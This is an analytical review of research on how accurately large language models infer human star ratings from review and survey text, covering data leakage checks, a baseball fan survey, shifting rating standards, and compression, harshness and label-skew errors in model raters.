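The large models in these star-rating tests date from 2024 or earlier, and few tests compare the newest models' ratings with the stars reviewers gave. The June 2026 prompt tests described earlier included newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but used film sentences that readers had labelled. Winter and colleagues repeated their analysis of review helpfulness with GPT-5-nano and reached the same conclusions, but that doesn't show how often the model's ratings matched reviewers' stars.

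Newer models may well do better than GPT-4, as GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the hotel reviews, but the app study gives some reason to expect future gains to be smaller. Large models from OpenAI, Google and Meta all matched between 74% and 75% of the stars, and even RoBERTa, after training on about 160,000 of these reviews, matched only 80%. Such different models would probably not have scored so similarly if reading ability were the only limit.

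There is less evidence for other languages, and many tests measure only whether a model can tell positive reviews from negative ones. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026), for example, uses 500 French and 500 Japanese Amazon reviews but excludes three-star reviews and merges the other star ratings into two classes.

Avram, Antonie and colleagues (2026), in *RoIt-XMASA*, collected 36,000 Italian and Romanian reviews of books, films and music with one, two, four or five stars. Five stars was the most common rating, at 32%. Llama 3.1 8B, with five examples in the prompt, had the highest F1 of four small open models, at 0.58. The researchers also fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model, which reached 0.62 with ordinary training and 0.66 with a method that discouraged it from relying on features specific to one language or product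 type.

All four prompted models did better in Italian than in Romanian. DeepSeek-R1-8B had the smallest gap, with 0.61 in Italian and 0.57 in Romanian. The Romanian figures are hard to interpret because all the music reviews and some of the book reviews were translated from English. Llama 3.1 8B was also the weakest of the seven models on the English app reviews, so we can't infer much from these results about how a large model would do in either language.

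*100,000+ Movie Reviews from Kazakhstan* (2026) covers reviews in Russian, Kazakh or a mixture of the two, 11,309 of which include the reviewer's rating. The researchers grouped these ratings into five classes and hid any score mentioned in the text, such as "8 out of 10". This was sensible, because a model could otherwise copy the score instead of inferring a rating from the opinion. Every model they tested had an F1 between 0.51 and 0.55, counting each class equally. GPT-4's F1 of 0.57 on the English app reviews, calculated the same way, is close to that range, though the data and classes differ.

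### Whether the models had already seen the reviews

A model may also have seen public test reviews and their ratings during training, because developers train language models on text from the web, where the stars often appear next to the review. Researchers call this data contamination or leakage. The app reviews date from 2011 to July 2023, before the release of most of the models in that study, and Wang, Erqsous and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may include similar content. The hotel reviews come from a collection that other researchers published in 2016.

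One test for leaked data is whether a model can recite it. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the name of a dataset, the beginning of a text from it and the text's label, and asked for the rest word for word. They treated a dataset as leaked if, among ten texts, the model reproduced at least one exactly or two almost exactly. To check the method, they trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets, and it then reproduced at least one text from each.

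They found no sign that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had seen the five-star Yelp reviews, in either the training or the test part of the dataset. GPT-4 reproduced a film review from the training part of the IMDB collection. One automatic measure of word overlap suggested that GPT-3.5 had seen the Yelp reviews, but human judges disagreed, and the measure was right in only 7 of 14 cases for GPT-3.5.

The Yelp result is reassuring but weak evidence. If GPT-4 could recite one in ten of the test reviews, a sample of ten would include none of them 35% of the time. A model might also learn from a review and its stars without being able to recite the text.

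*MEGA* (2023), which tests models in many languages, uses less direct checks for leakage. The researchers asked GPT-4 to fill in a description of each dataset, checked whether the test data were visible online, and compared release dates. They concluded that there was a notable chance of leakage. A correct description only suggests leakage, because a model can reproduce a dataset's description without having been trained on its contents.

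A model may also be able to identify the item under review. With a famous film, for example, it can predict a rating from the film's reputation instead of the reviewer's opinion. *Learning Personalized Alignment for Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) describes a way to test for this using film synopses and their IMDb scores. The researchers asked GPT-4 to name each film and counted the film as memorised if the answer was right. They also tested GPT-4 on shortened synopses without identifying names. The same approach would work for reviews of films, hotels or well-known products.

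The most direct check is to use reviews written after the model's training ended. Krugmann and Hartmann (2024), in *Sentiment Analysis in the Age of Generative AI*, did this with Amazon headphone reviews from 2022. GPT-4 correctly classified 93.5% of them as positive or negative, about the same as its average of 93.1% over 16 datasets. That average includes social media posts, which were harder. A closer comparison is with the study's five other sets of full-length Amazon reviews:

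| Model | Five older Amazon sets, average | 2022 headphone reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.0% | 93.5% |
| Llama 2 | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.9% | 88.5% |
| SiEBERT | 98.6% | 93.0% |

The three prompted models did slightly worse on the new reviews, but each set had only about 200 reviews, so differences this small could easily be chance. Some of the headphone reviews may also predate the end of Llama 2's training data in September 2022. SiEBERT, a classifier trained on many public review collections, dropped more, by 5.6 points. It may have learned from some of the older test sets, but headphone reviews could also be harder to classify.

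A task with two answers leaves little room for leakage to raise the score, since these models were already right about nine times in ten. Matching five star levels leaves more. The possible effect is easy to estimate for a model that always gives the right answer when it remembers a review. If A is the exact match in the test and c is the share of reviews it remembers, its exact match on the other reviews is:

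(A − c) / (1 − c)

GPT-4's exact match on the app reviews (A) is 75.2%. If it had memorized the stars of 5% of the reviews, its exact match on the rest would be 73.9%. If it had memorized 20%, that figure would be 69.0%, well above the 60% from always answering "five". Even 20% seems high for app store reviews, most of which have probably never been copied widely. GPT-4 matched only 39% of the four-star reviews, so it can have memorized and used the ratings of at most 39% of them.

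## Why the text does not settle the rating

Even the best classifier failed to match the user's star rating on one app review in five. One likely reason is that many reviews fit more than one rating. The baseball survey is useful for examining this because each fan chose a number and then immediately explained it.

### Ratings from the fans' explanations

Five Major League Baseball teams surveyed people who had attended a game between March and June 2025. They asked each fan to rate the day from 0 to 10, then repeated the fan's number and asked why they had chosen it. Hong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only the written explanation. They work for Dimension Labs, which sells the annotation platform they used, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

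The model matched the fan's rating exactly for 36% of comments and came within one point for 67%. Always answering 10 would match about 32% of the ratings, and always answering 9 would come within one point of 65%. Other measures show more clearly that the model learned something from the comments. Its ratings correlated with the fans' at 0.82, and its mean absolute error was 1.29 points. The best constant answer on that last measure, 8, would have an error of 1.91 points.

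The model's ratings were also 0.96 points too low on average. The shortfall was largest, at 1.64 points, among fans who gave a 7 or 8. Among fans who gave 0 to 2, the model's ratings were 1.2 points too high.

Hong and colleagues ran the same prompt three times. Any two runs gave identical ratings to 87% of comments and differed by more than one point on only 0.1%. They compare this favourably with agreement between human coders, but those coders are different people, and running one model three times is more like asking one person three times. Repeatable ratings can also be inaccurate. One fan gave the day a 10, but the model gave it a 5 in all three runs.

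### A better prompt and a newer model

In a follow-up, *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) tried to improve these results on the same survey. In a new prompt, they told the model to rely on the fan's overall verdict if the comment contained one, and otherwise to weigh the good points against the bad. They also told it not to lower the rating too much for a minor complaint when the rest of the comment was very positive. The last row of the table, calculated from their counts, shows a rater that ignores the comments.

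| Prompt and model | Exact match | Within one | MAE | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, GPT-4.1 | 36% | 67% | 1.29 | −0.96 |
| New, GPT-4.1 | 39% | 69% | 1.22 | −0.83 |
| New, GPT-5.2 | 32% | 67% | 1.38 | −1.09 |
| New, GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | 61% | 1.51 | −1.18 |
| Always 9 | 16% | 65% | 1.96 | +1.32 |

The new prompt raised GPT-4.1's within-one agreement by two percentage points. GPT-5.2 with the new prompt did no better than GPT-4.1 with the original.

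Much of the small gain seems to come from the model giving higher ratings. Among fans who gave a 10, the share of model ratings within one point of the fan's rose from 90% to 93%, but among those who gave a 1, it fell from 68% to 62%. GPT-5.2 rated more harshly and came within one point for 80% of the fans who gave a 1, so the setups differ partly in which fans they misjudge.

The wording of the comment made a much larger difference. Hong and colleagues sorted the comments by whether they contained words from lists of positive and negative terms, with these results for the new prompt on GPT-4.1:

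| Listed words in the comment | Comments | Exact match | Within one | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 4,239 | 53% | 86% | 0.69 |
| Positive and negative | 767 | 33% | 68% | 1.20 |
| None | 4,189 | 31% | 58% | 1.58 |
| Negative only | 801 | 19% | 44% | 2.06 |

They conclude that the text limits how closely a model's ratings can agree with human ones, and that changing the prompt or model cannot raise this limit. Some limit must exist, because if two fans write practically the same comment and give different ratings, no method that uses only the comment can match both.

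But the difference between 86% and 44% does not show the highest accuracy possible from the text. Most of the plainly positive comments presumably came from fans who gave a 9 or 10, so a rater that gave every comment the same high score would also do well on them. Negative comments can accompany a much wider range of ratings, which makes them harder for any method to rate.

In the original prompt, Hong and colleagues told the model to use only evidence in the comment, which discourages it from taking into account that most fans give high ratings. They left that instruction out of the new prompt, which may explain some of the gain. Neither prompt included rated examples or information about how fans usually rate a game, and adding either might raise the model's ratings by more than the new instructions did.

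### What fans write about and what they rate

Hong and colleagues attribute the model's low ratings to a difference between how fans choose a number and how they write a comment. The number reflects the whole day, including the comfortable seat, the cold beer and perhaps years of loyalty to the team. When fans write a comment, they pick out what was memorable or annoying and leave out things that hardly seem worth reporting, such as a comfortable seat. The model has only the comment. One fan who gave a survey rating of 10 wrote "A 10 but rating this exact game a 2", and the model answered 2.

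The pattern of errors fits this account. When GPT-4.1 with the new prompt was off by two points or more, its rating was too low 86% of the time. The top of the scale explains only part of this. The model could not rate two points too high when a fan gave a 9 or 10, but those fans account for about a fifth of these errors. The model was also off by two points or more on 39% of comments that mentioned queues or waiting, compared with 29% of the others.

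Fans had also rated the parking, food, staff and other parts of the day separately. Each of those ratings had at most a negligible correlation with the size of the model's error, so overreaction to one kind of complaint did not explain the error.

The survey's wording may be another cause. Fans were asked to explain a rating they had just chosen, and someone who gave an 8 may well list only what kept the day from being a 10. Without the rating, that list looks like a description of a bad day. This would explain why the shortfall was largest for ratings of 7 and 8. Hong and colleagues argue that the wording strengthens their case, because even fans who had to justify their rating wrote about something else. But if the wording caused part of the shortfall, it should be smaller for comments answering "How was your day?"

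### Negative models and generous fans

Hong and colleagues acknowledge two other possible explanations. The first is that the model gives complaints too much weight. Models learn from many reviews in which complaints accompany low stars, so they may also predict low stars when baseball fans complain, even though these fans seem more forgiving.

At least some of the gap depends on the model. With the same prompt and comments, the average shortfall ranged from 0.83 points for GPT-4.1 to 1.18 for GPT-4.1-mini. A difference between what fans write and what they feel cannot explain that variation.

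Hong and colleagues also see the gain from the new prompt as a sign that it corrected a negative bias. This is less convincing. A warning about minor complaints should help most with comments that mix praise and complaints, but within-one agreement stayed at 68% on those and rose by two or three points on the other types.

Large models have been much less harsh on ordinary reviews. GPT-4 and GPT-4o rated the app and hotel reviews less than 0.1 stars too low on average. This comparison does not settle the matter, because a model could have learned how reviewers use stars and still be wrong about fans.

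Fans may instead give higher ratings than they feel the day deserved, perhaps out of loyalty or politeness. Hong and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they argue that it would inflate all the ratings equally, and they did not find that pattern.

Ratings and text need not inflate equally, however. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied an online labour market where employers rated workers publicly and, for a time, also privately. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave at least four stars out of five in public. Almost no employers rated a worker well in private and poorly in public. When the platform began showing workers' average private scores to future employers, those scores immediately started to rise, but the sentiment of the written feedback changed little.

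Baseball fans have less reason to inflate a rating, since they are judging a day out rather than a person who might lose work. Still, this kind of inflation would produce high ratings with unhappy comments. Asking for ratings may also raise them. Chen and colleagues cite research in which hotels' ratings rose by 0.15 stars after the hotels joined TripAdvisor's program for soliciting reviews, although the rise may only reflect a different mix of guests responding.

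### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most useful missing test is to have people read the same comments without the ratings and estimate the rating each fan gave. Hong and colleagues did not do this, but they expect that human readers would also get the fans' ratings wrong. This is plausible, because Winter and colleagues found that readers of product reviews tended to misjudge the same reviews that GPT-4 did. But that finding does not show that readers of the baseball comments would guess a whole point too low.

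If readers matched the fans on average, the fault would lie with the model. If they were also a point too low, the cause would be either what the fans wrote or the numbers they gave. Return visits could help to distinguish those two:

| Main cause of the gap | Readers' estimates | Return visits by fans who complained but gave a 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fans write about what stood out | Too low | As frequent as for other fans who gave a 10 |
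| The model is too negative | About right | As frequent as for other fans who gave a 10 |
| Fans inflate their ratings | Too low | Less frequent |

Return visits would be a rough test, because loyal fans may come back even after a bad day. A second, anonymous rating, like the private rating in the labour market, would be more direct.

Ratings can also depend on whether people rate before or after writing. In *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 219 people to recall a good or bad restaurant visit, then randomly assigned them to rate it before or after writing about it. Good visits averaged 4.86 out of 5 when people rated first and 4.21 when they wrote first. Bad visits averaged 1.87 and 2.24, respectively.

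If baseball fans who wrote their comments before rating also gave ratings closer to the model's, that would suggest that fans normally base the comment and the number on different parts of the day. The study's design is more useful than its results, though. Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.92 for the group that averaged 4.86, but with that average on a five-point scale, the standard deviation can't exceed about 0.74.

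Hong and colleagues propose rewriting comments to make the complaints more or less prominent, then checking whether the model's rating changes. The rating would probably change under any of these explanations, so this test would not help much in choosing between them.

### Differences between authors

Even a complete account of someone's day would not show how that person uses the rating scale. On Yelp, a quarter of users average below 3.38 stars and another quarter average above 4.33, according to *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters*. Some of that difference must come from where people eat, but some probably comes from how generously they rate.

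*Fault of Our Stars* (2026) compares stars with the sentiment of the text in 16,156 reviews of tourist attractions in Sri Lanka. The two disagreed in 18.6% of reviews, though some of these cases may be mistakes by the model that measured the sentiment. Most mismatches were of two types, labelled "Conservative Rater" and "Obligatory 5-Star". Judging by the names, some people praise a place but hold back stars, while others give five almost automatically. Telling a model to rate more generously or more strictly would make its ratings more accurate for one group and less accurate for the other. Other rated reviews by the same person could show which group that person belongs to, but survey comments seldom come with any.

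### Standards that change over time

The star rating that accompanies the same words can also change over time. In the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, employers who called someone's work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Over roughly the same period, the average rating on the platform rose from 3.74 to 4.85.

To find out how much of that rise reflected happier employers, Filippas and colleagues trained a model to predict ratings from feedback written early in the period and applied it to later feedback. The predicted ratings rose much less than the real ones. The researchers estimate that more than half of the increase over six years came from lower standards.

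Fang, Wu and Sun, in *Shifting Standards or Changing Preferences?*, used language models to separate the same two causes in nearly seven million Yelp reviews, where both one-star and five-star ratings had become more common. They attribute 65% of the rise in five-star ratings to a change in how people used the scale, and 80% of the rise in one-star ratings to worse experiences. A model that applied the old standard to new reviews would therefore give fewer five-star ratings than the reviewers did, but it would still match most of the additional one-star ratings.

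Janßen and Ribar (2023), in *In Vi(vi)no Veritas?*, found a similar gap between ratings and text in over five million wine reviews from 2014 to 2020. The ratings rose strongly, but the text did not become correspondingly more positive.

These comparisons use the text as a fixed reference, but language changes too. *Variation over Time in the Language of Online Reviews* describes how reviews became more polarized and intense over 20 years, even after allowing for their ratings. If people now use "terrible" for milder disappointments, part of the increase from 1.4 to 2.4 stars comes from the word becoming weaker rather than employers becoming more lenient. Either way, a model that learned the older usage would rate new reviews incorrectly.

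Standards can also become stricter. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from a site where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same internet address, so a change in who was voting does not explain the increase. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, people's choices of the better answer showed no such trend. This suggests that comparing the ratings of two products reviewed in the same months is safer than comparing one product's ratings over several years.

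A redesigned rating form can have a similar effect. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) covers the ride-sharing site BlaBlaCar, which until February 2014 asked only whether users would travel with the person again. When the site changed its rating system, average ratings shifted, but the sentiment of the reviews stayed much the same.

### What counts as an error

If the goal is to predict the author's rating, any difference from it is an error, even if the model's interpretation is sensible. But some of these errors are unavoidable. Suppose 100 fans write much the same comment about a great game and terrible queues, and 45 of them give a 9, 35 an 8 and 20 a 6. No single answer can match more than 45 of them. Always answering 8 gives the lowest possible MAE, 0.85 points. A model that always answers 5 has an MAE of 3.05, so better information about how such fans rate could remove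 2.2 points of its error.

The comments do not reveal how each fan weighed the day, so individual ratings are hard to predict. Hong and colleagues treat part of the model's average shortfall as something no prompt or model can fix for the same reason, but a model could still avoid a consistent shortfall. If fans who complain about queues usually give an 8, a model can learn to answer 8 without knowing why they forgive the queues. Hong and colleagues themselves recommend correcting the ratings with a simple conversion table.

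The scatter around the average is harder to remove. The fans' ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so with a correlation of 0.82, the best straight-line adjustment of the model's ratings would leave this root mean squared error:

2.4 × √(1 − 0.82²) ≈ 1.4 points

A model that understood the comments better might reduce this further, so the unavoidable part is at most about 1.4 points.

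Hong and colleagues also argue that the gap is useful and that users should not try to eliminate it. They say that fans who give a high rating but write mostly about problems have "fragile satisfaction", and suggest that these fans' ratings could soon fall. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they did not follow the fans over time to test it.

The model may still be useful for finding problems. With the new prompt, GPT-4.1 identified 94% of the fans who gave a low rating, but 43% of the fans it flagged had given a higher one. One of them had arrived to find their ticketed section closed. The model gave that comment a 1, but the fan had given the day a 5. Although this is a false alarm if the goal is to find low ratings, a club looking for complaints to answer would want to see the comment. The club could test how well the model finds such complaints by comparing its flags with staff decisions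 about which comments need a reply.

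## Errors toward the middle, toward harshness and toward favoured stars

Some of a model's errors follow a pattern, which makes them easier to correct than random ones. The right correction depends on the pattern, and three common ones are easy to confuse. Central tendency means that the model avoids the ends of the scale, so its ratings fall in a narrow range. Harshness makes all ratings too low by about the same amount, and leniency makes them too high in the same way. Label skew means that the model uses some ratings more often than people do and others less often.

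The table shows how many stars three invented raters would give to reviews at each level.

| Reviewer's stars | Compressed rater | Harsh rater | Rater that favours four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In a table of counts with the reviewers' stars in the rows and the model's in the columns, exact matches lie on the diagonal. Compression toward the middle leaves the columns at the two ends nearly empty. Harshness shifts counts to the lower-star side of the diagonal in every row except that of the lowest rating, where the model can't go any lower. Label skew puts too many reviews from several rows into one column.

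All three raters give four stars to five-star reviews, so they look much alike on a site where most reviews have five stars. On the 100 example reviews used earlier to compare measures of agreement, the compressed rater and the rater that favours four both have a mean signed error of −0.52. Neither is harsh across the whole scale, although a negative average suggests it. Each one's actual error is visible only in the few reviews with one, two or three stars.

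### Two ways to group the errors

A common check for central tendency is to group the texts by their human rating and calculate the model's average rating in each group. If these averages are too high for the worst experiences and too low for the best, that doesn't show that the model avoids the ends of the scale, because a rater without that bias produces the same pattern.

Such a rater is calibrated, meaning that the comments it rates 7 have an average human rating of 7, and likewise for every other rating. A comment usually leaves some doubt about which rating its writer gave. People who gave a 10 and people who gave an 8 may write the same thing, in which case 9 is a sensible answer. Since 10 is the highest possible rating, the rater's only possible error on a comment from someone who gave a 10 is to rate it too low.

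A simple linear model shows how large this effect is. Let r be the correlation between human and model ratings, and let s_h and s_m be their standard deviations. The slopes of the two best-fitting straight lines are:

rise in the model's average per human point = r × s_m / s_h

rise in the human average per model point = r × s_h / s_m

For a calibrated rater, the second slope is 1, so s_m = r × s_h. Putting this into the first formula gives a slope of r², which is 0.67 for the baseball survey's correlation of 0.82. The calibrated rater's average rises by only 0.67 points for each point of the human rating, so its ratings look compressed when grouped by the human rating.

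The formula also shows that a calibrated rater's standard deviation is 82% of that of the human ratings, so a narrow spread doesn't prove compression either. If a rater with the same correlation matched the human spread, both slopes would be 0.82. Its high ratings would be too high on average and its low ratings too low.

Grouping texts by the model's rating gives a proper test of whether the model compresses its ratings. If it does, the texts it rates 9 have an average human rating above 9, and those it rates 2 have an average below 2. The human average then rises by more than one point for each point the model's rating rises. If the model's ratings are instead too high or too low by a constant amount, the human average rises by exactly one point. If it rises by less than one point, the model exaggerates the differences between texts.

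Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, recognises this problem in an audit of 12 models that graded essays. On 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000, the models rated the weakest fifth an average of 62 points higher than humans did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Sunkavalli points out that the effect described above, known as regression to the mean, produces this same pattern, and treats the two figures as upper bounds.

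Two trained people scored each essay in four sets of English essays. In an exploratory check, Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first person's score and compared the models' scores with the second person's, so that chance errors by the first person couldn't create a false trend. On two sets, all 11 models scored better essays more harshly, while the two people's scores showed no such trend against each other. The trend was absent on another set and reversed on a set of long narrative essays.

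This check is better than the usual one, but a calibrated model could still fail it. If a model can't distinguish good essays from excellent ones, the most accurate choice is to score both in between. Its scores will then be closer together than those of a person who can see the difference. The check therefore shows that the models separated good and bad essays less than people did on two of the sets, but not that stretching the models' scores would make them more accurate.

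### Whether the baseball ratings are compressed

Hong and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's ratings of the baseball comments as "compressed", but their results do not fit that description. They grouped the comments by the model's rating, which is the right way to test for compression. Fans whose comments GPT-4.1 rated 10 had given an average of 9.9, and those whose comments it rated 6 had given an average of 7.4. The fans' average therefore rises by only 2.5 when the model's rating rises by 4. If the ratings were compressed, the fans' average would rise by more than 4.

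Grouping by the fans' ratings leads to the same conclusion when the results are compared with those of a calibrated rater. The middle column below comes from the errors Hong and colleagues report at each fan rating. The last column uses the linear model with a correlation of 0.82, and is approximate because real ratings stop at 0 and 10.

| Fan's rating | GPT-4.1's average | Calibrated rater's average |
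|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Over all the comments, GPT-4.1's average rating rose by about 0.91 points for each one-point rise in the fans' ratings, compared with 0.67 for a calibrated rater. Together with the correlation, this implies that its ratings spread about 11% more widely than the fans'. GPT-4.1 rated the unhappiest fans' comments higher than the fans did, but the table shows that a calibrated rater would have rated them higher still, so GPT-4.1 was not lenient by that standard.

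In the follow-up study by Hong and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was accurate on the most enthusiastic comments and harsh on middling ones. When the model gave a rating from 4 to 8, the fans' ratings averaged 0.7 to 2.2 points higher. Adding a point to every model rating would not correct this, because the tens would then be too high.

The word "compressed" fits the fans' averages, which cover a narrower range than the model's ratings. Hong and colleagues may have meant this, but they also link the compression to models that avoid extremes and concentrate on the middle of the scale. That is hard to reconcile with their own chart of the ratings, which they describe as showing a shift from 9 and 10 down to between 2 and 4, below the middle.

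The word fits GPT-4.1-mini better, at least at the top of the scale. Among fans who had chosen 10, GPT-4.1 matched that rating for 68%, while GPT-4.1-mini, given the same prompt, matched it for only 12% and gave most of the others a 9. Calculations from the study's figures suggest that roughly four in five of the fans GPT-4.1-mini rated 9 had chosen 10, so a 9 from this model was usually too low. It also matched only 3% of the fans' zeros, compared with 12% for GPT-4.1.

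### Clock drawings

The most detailed study of central tendency in recent models used pictures instead of text. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score drawings from a screening test for cognitive impairment. The person being screened draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a rater scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The 597 drawings came from a long-running study of older Americans, with 100 at each score from 1 to 5 and 97 at 0.

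GPT-5 was within one point of the human score for 92% of drawings, compared with 91% for the best image model trained on such drawings. GPT-5's mean absolute error was higher, at 0.67 points compared with 0.52. People gave 97 drawings a 0, and GPT-5 gave 57 of those a 1. People gave 100 drawings a 5, and GPT-5 gave 60 of those a 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only three of those 100 a 5.

These figures group the drawings by human score, so some apparent compression is unavoidable. Comparing GPT-5 with the model trained on thousands of human scores is more informative because the same effect applies to both. GPT-5 made errors toward the middle on 34.0% of drawings, compared with 25.6% for the trained model. But for each additional point in the human score, GPT-5's average score rose only 0.05 points less than the trained model's, and the confidence interval for that difference nearly includes zero,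 so GPT-5 was only slightly more compressed by this measure.

GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 drawings with a human score of 5 and to 26 with a human score of 4, so its fives were too high on average. Its fours seem to have been about right on average. They included 60 drawings with a human score of 5, but the study's figures on detecting impairment imply that they also included about 54 with a 4 and up to about 50 with a 3 or lower.

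Zhang, Elluri and colleagues argue that GPT-5 can give a 5, as the 26 cases show, but tends not to when a drawing deserves one. A simpler explanation is that it couldn't tell drawings that deserved a 4 from those that deserved a 5, since it gave a 5 to 26% of the first group and 22% of the second. This is a worse problem than compression, because stretching the scores would not separate the two groups.

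The evidence is stronger for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave a 3 or lower to about 72% of the drawings that humans scored 4 or 5, and a 4 or 5 to only about 1% of the others. A harsh rater would also score good drawings too low, but the researchers report that Gemini rated the worst drawings too high as well.

The even mix of scores affects these conclusions. If most people in a clinic drew accurate clocks, far more of GPT-5's fours would go to drawings that humans scored 5, so its fours would be too low on average. The same model can therefore look calibrated on a balanced benchmark and compressed on real data. Product reviews are a similar case because many of them have five stars.

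Adding examples to the prompt reduced but did not eliminate the errors at the ends of the scale. With 30 scored drawings in the prompt, five for each score, GPT-5 matched 52% of the fives instead of 22%, and 41% of the zeros instead of 35%. The researchers also removed the medical terms from the prompt, in case they made the model cautious. GPT-5 then matched only 5% of the fives, so the medical terms had evidently been helping.

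They suggest that training on human feedback may pass on people's reluctance to give extreme scores, but they did not test this. It is also uncertain how far results from drawings apply to reviews, where the verdict is in words.

### Harsh and lenient models

Essay grading provides the most consistent evidence of harshness. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested three Llama 3.1 models and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on almost 40,000 essays from three collections. Each model was given a short prompt and a longer one with the full grading criteria. In all 30 combinations of model, collection and prompt, the model's average score was below the human average, by 0.05 to 1.57 points on scales of 1 to 5 or 1 to 6.

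The gap depended heavily on what the model was grading. With the short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored the grammar of English learners' essays 1.04 points too low but their cohesion only 0.12 points too low. In another collection, it scored content 0.18 points too high. Kucia and colleagues suggest that people forgive grammar mistakes when the message is clear. They also note that the prompts did not give the writers' age or language background, which human graders often consider.

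Neither a larger model nor a longer prompt reliably reduced harshness. Llama 3.1 405B was harsher than the 70B model in all six comparisons. Putting the full criteria in the prompt reduced the 70B model's harshness from 0.39 points to 0.05 on essays with a single overall score, but increased it in the two collections with separate scores for each trait.

Hong and colleagues cite this study to support their view that language models have a stable negative bias. The bias was nearly always in the same direction, but its size varied so much between models and traits that we can't use it to predict the offset on survey comments.

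Kucia and colleagues also report compression, because Llama 3.1 70B's scores varied less than the human scores. As shown above, a calibrated rater's scores would too. Their figures allow a better test, since the formula for quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) given earlier can be rearranged to find the covariance. For grammar with the short prompt, QWK was 0.203, the standard deviations were 0.69 for people and 0.54 for the model, and the average gap was 1.04:

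covariance = 0.203 × (0.69² + 0.54² + 1.04²) / 2 ≈ 0.19

rise in the human average per model point = 0.19 / 0.54² ≈ 0.64

The same calculation gives between 0.5 and 0.9 for all ten types of score with both prompts. These estimates are approximate because the published figures are averages over two parts of each collection, but all 20 are below 1, so an increase in the model's score went with a smaller increase in the human score. The 70B model used less of the scale than people did, but when it scored two essays differently, it still tended to exaggerate the difference.

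Sunkavalli found that models whose scores correlate about equally well with human scores can differ widely in harshness. On the Brazilian essays, the 12 models' average errors ranged from 30 points too high for Llama 3.3 70B to 189 points too low for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. On the four English sets, every model was harsher than the trained graders. The two graders' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while those of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33%.

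A new version of a model can also be much harsher or more lenient than the last. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite.

On several other tasks, models are too lenient. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), most models rated research papers higher than human reviewers did. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings were 1.5 to 2.4 points too high, depending on the conference and year, while GPT-5.4's were about half a point too low on two of the sets. A model's leniency on one task seems to be a poor predictor of its leniency on another. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient model on the Brazilian essays, but it scored the English essays too low by an average of 19% of the scale.

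*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that models overrated the relevance of search results far more often than they underrated it. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), a language model gave teachers' answers full credit more readily than human raters did, while an older type of machine-learning model was the strictest. In *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which tests models as graders of Russian text, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 generally gave higher grades than the experts did and largely avoided the middle grade.

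On ordinary reviews, the better models' ratings were, on average, almost no higher or lower than human ones. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the hotel reviews too low, but much of that error came from how often it gave one particular rating.

### Favoured ratings

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave three stars to 545 of the 1,000 hotel reviews, although only 110 of the reviewers had. GPT-4's skew toward three stars on the app reviews was much milder. Judging by that study's precision and recall figures, it gave three stars about 1.4 times as often, and five stars slightly less often, than users did.

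A large share of middle ratings doesn't prove label skew, because most of the texts may really be neutral. In *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model* (Suslov and Hashimoto, 2026), Google's Gemma 4 31B rated 10,889 sentences, each from a different literary work, from 1 (most negative) to 10 (most positive), and gave 41.5% of them a 5. Nobody rated these sentences by hand, and a random sentence from a novel may well express no feeling.

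The distribution suggests that Gemma favours some numbers. The middle of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5, so a neutral sentence could get a 5 or a 6, but Gemma gave 5 almost five times as often as 6. It also gave more 3s than 2s or 4s, and more 8s than 7s or 9s. This pattern is called heaping, and human readers might show some of it too.

Suslov and Hashimoto also tested Gemma on 1,923 sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, which two people had rated. For 84.1% of these, the average human rating was near neutral, between 4 and 6. Gemma's mean absolute error on the whole set was 0.82 points, compared with 0.60 for always answering 5. On the near-neutral sentences alone, the errors work out at about 0.77 and 0.34. This is the only test where Gemma can be checked against people, and its problem here was rating neutral sentences as too positive or too negative rather than giving too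 many fives.

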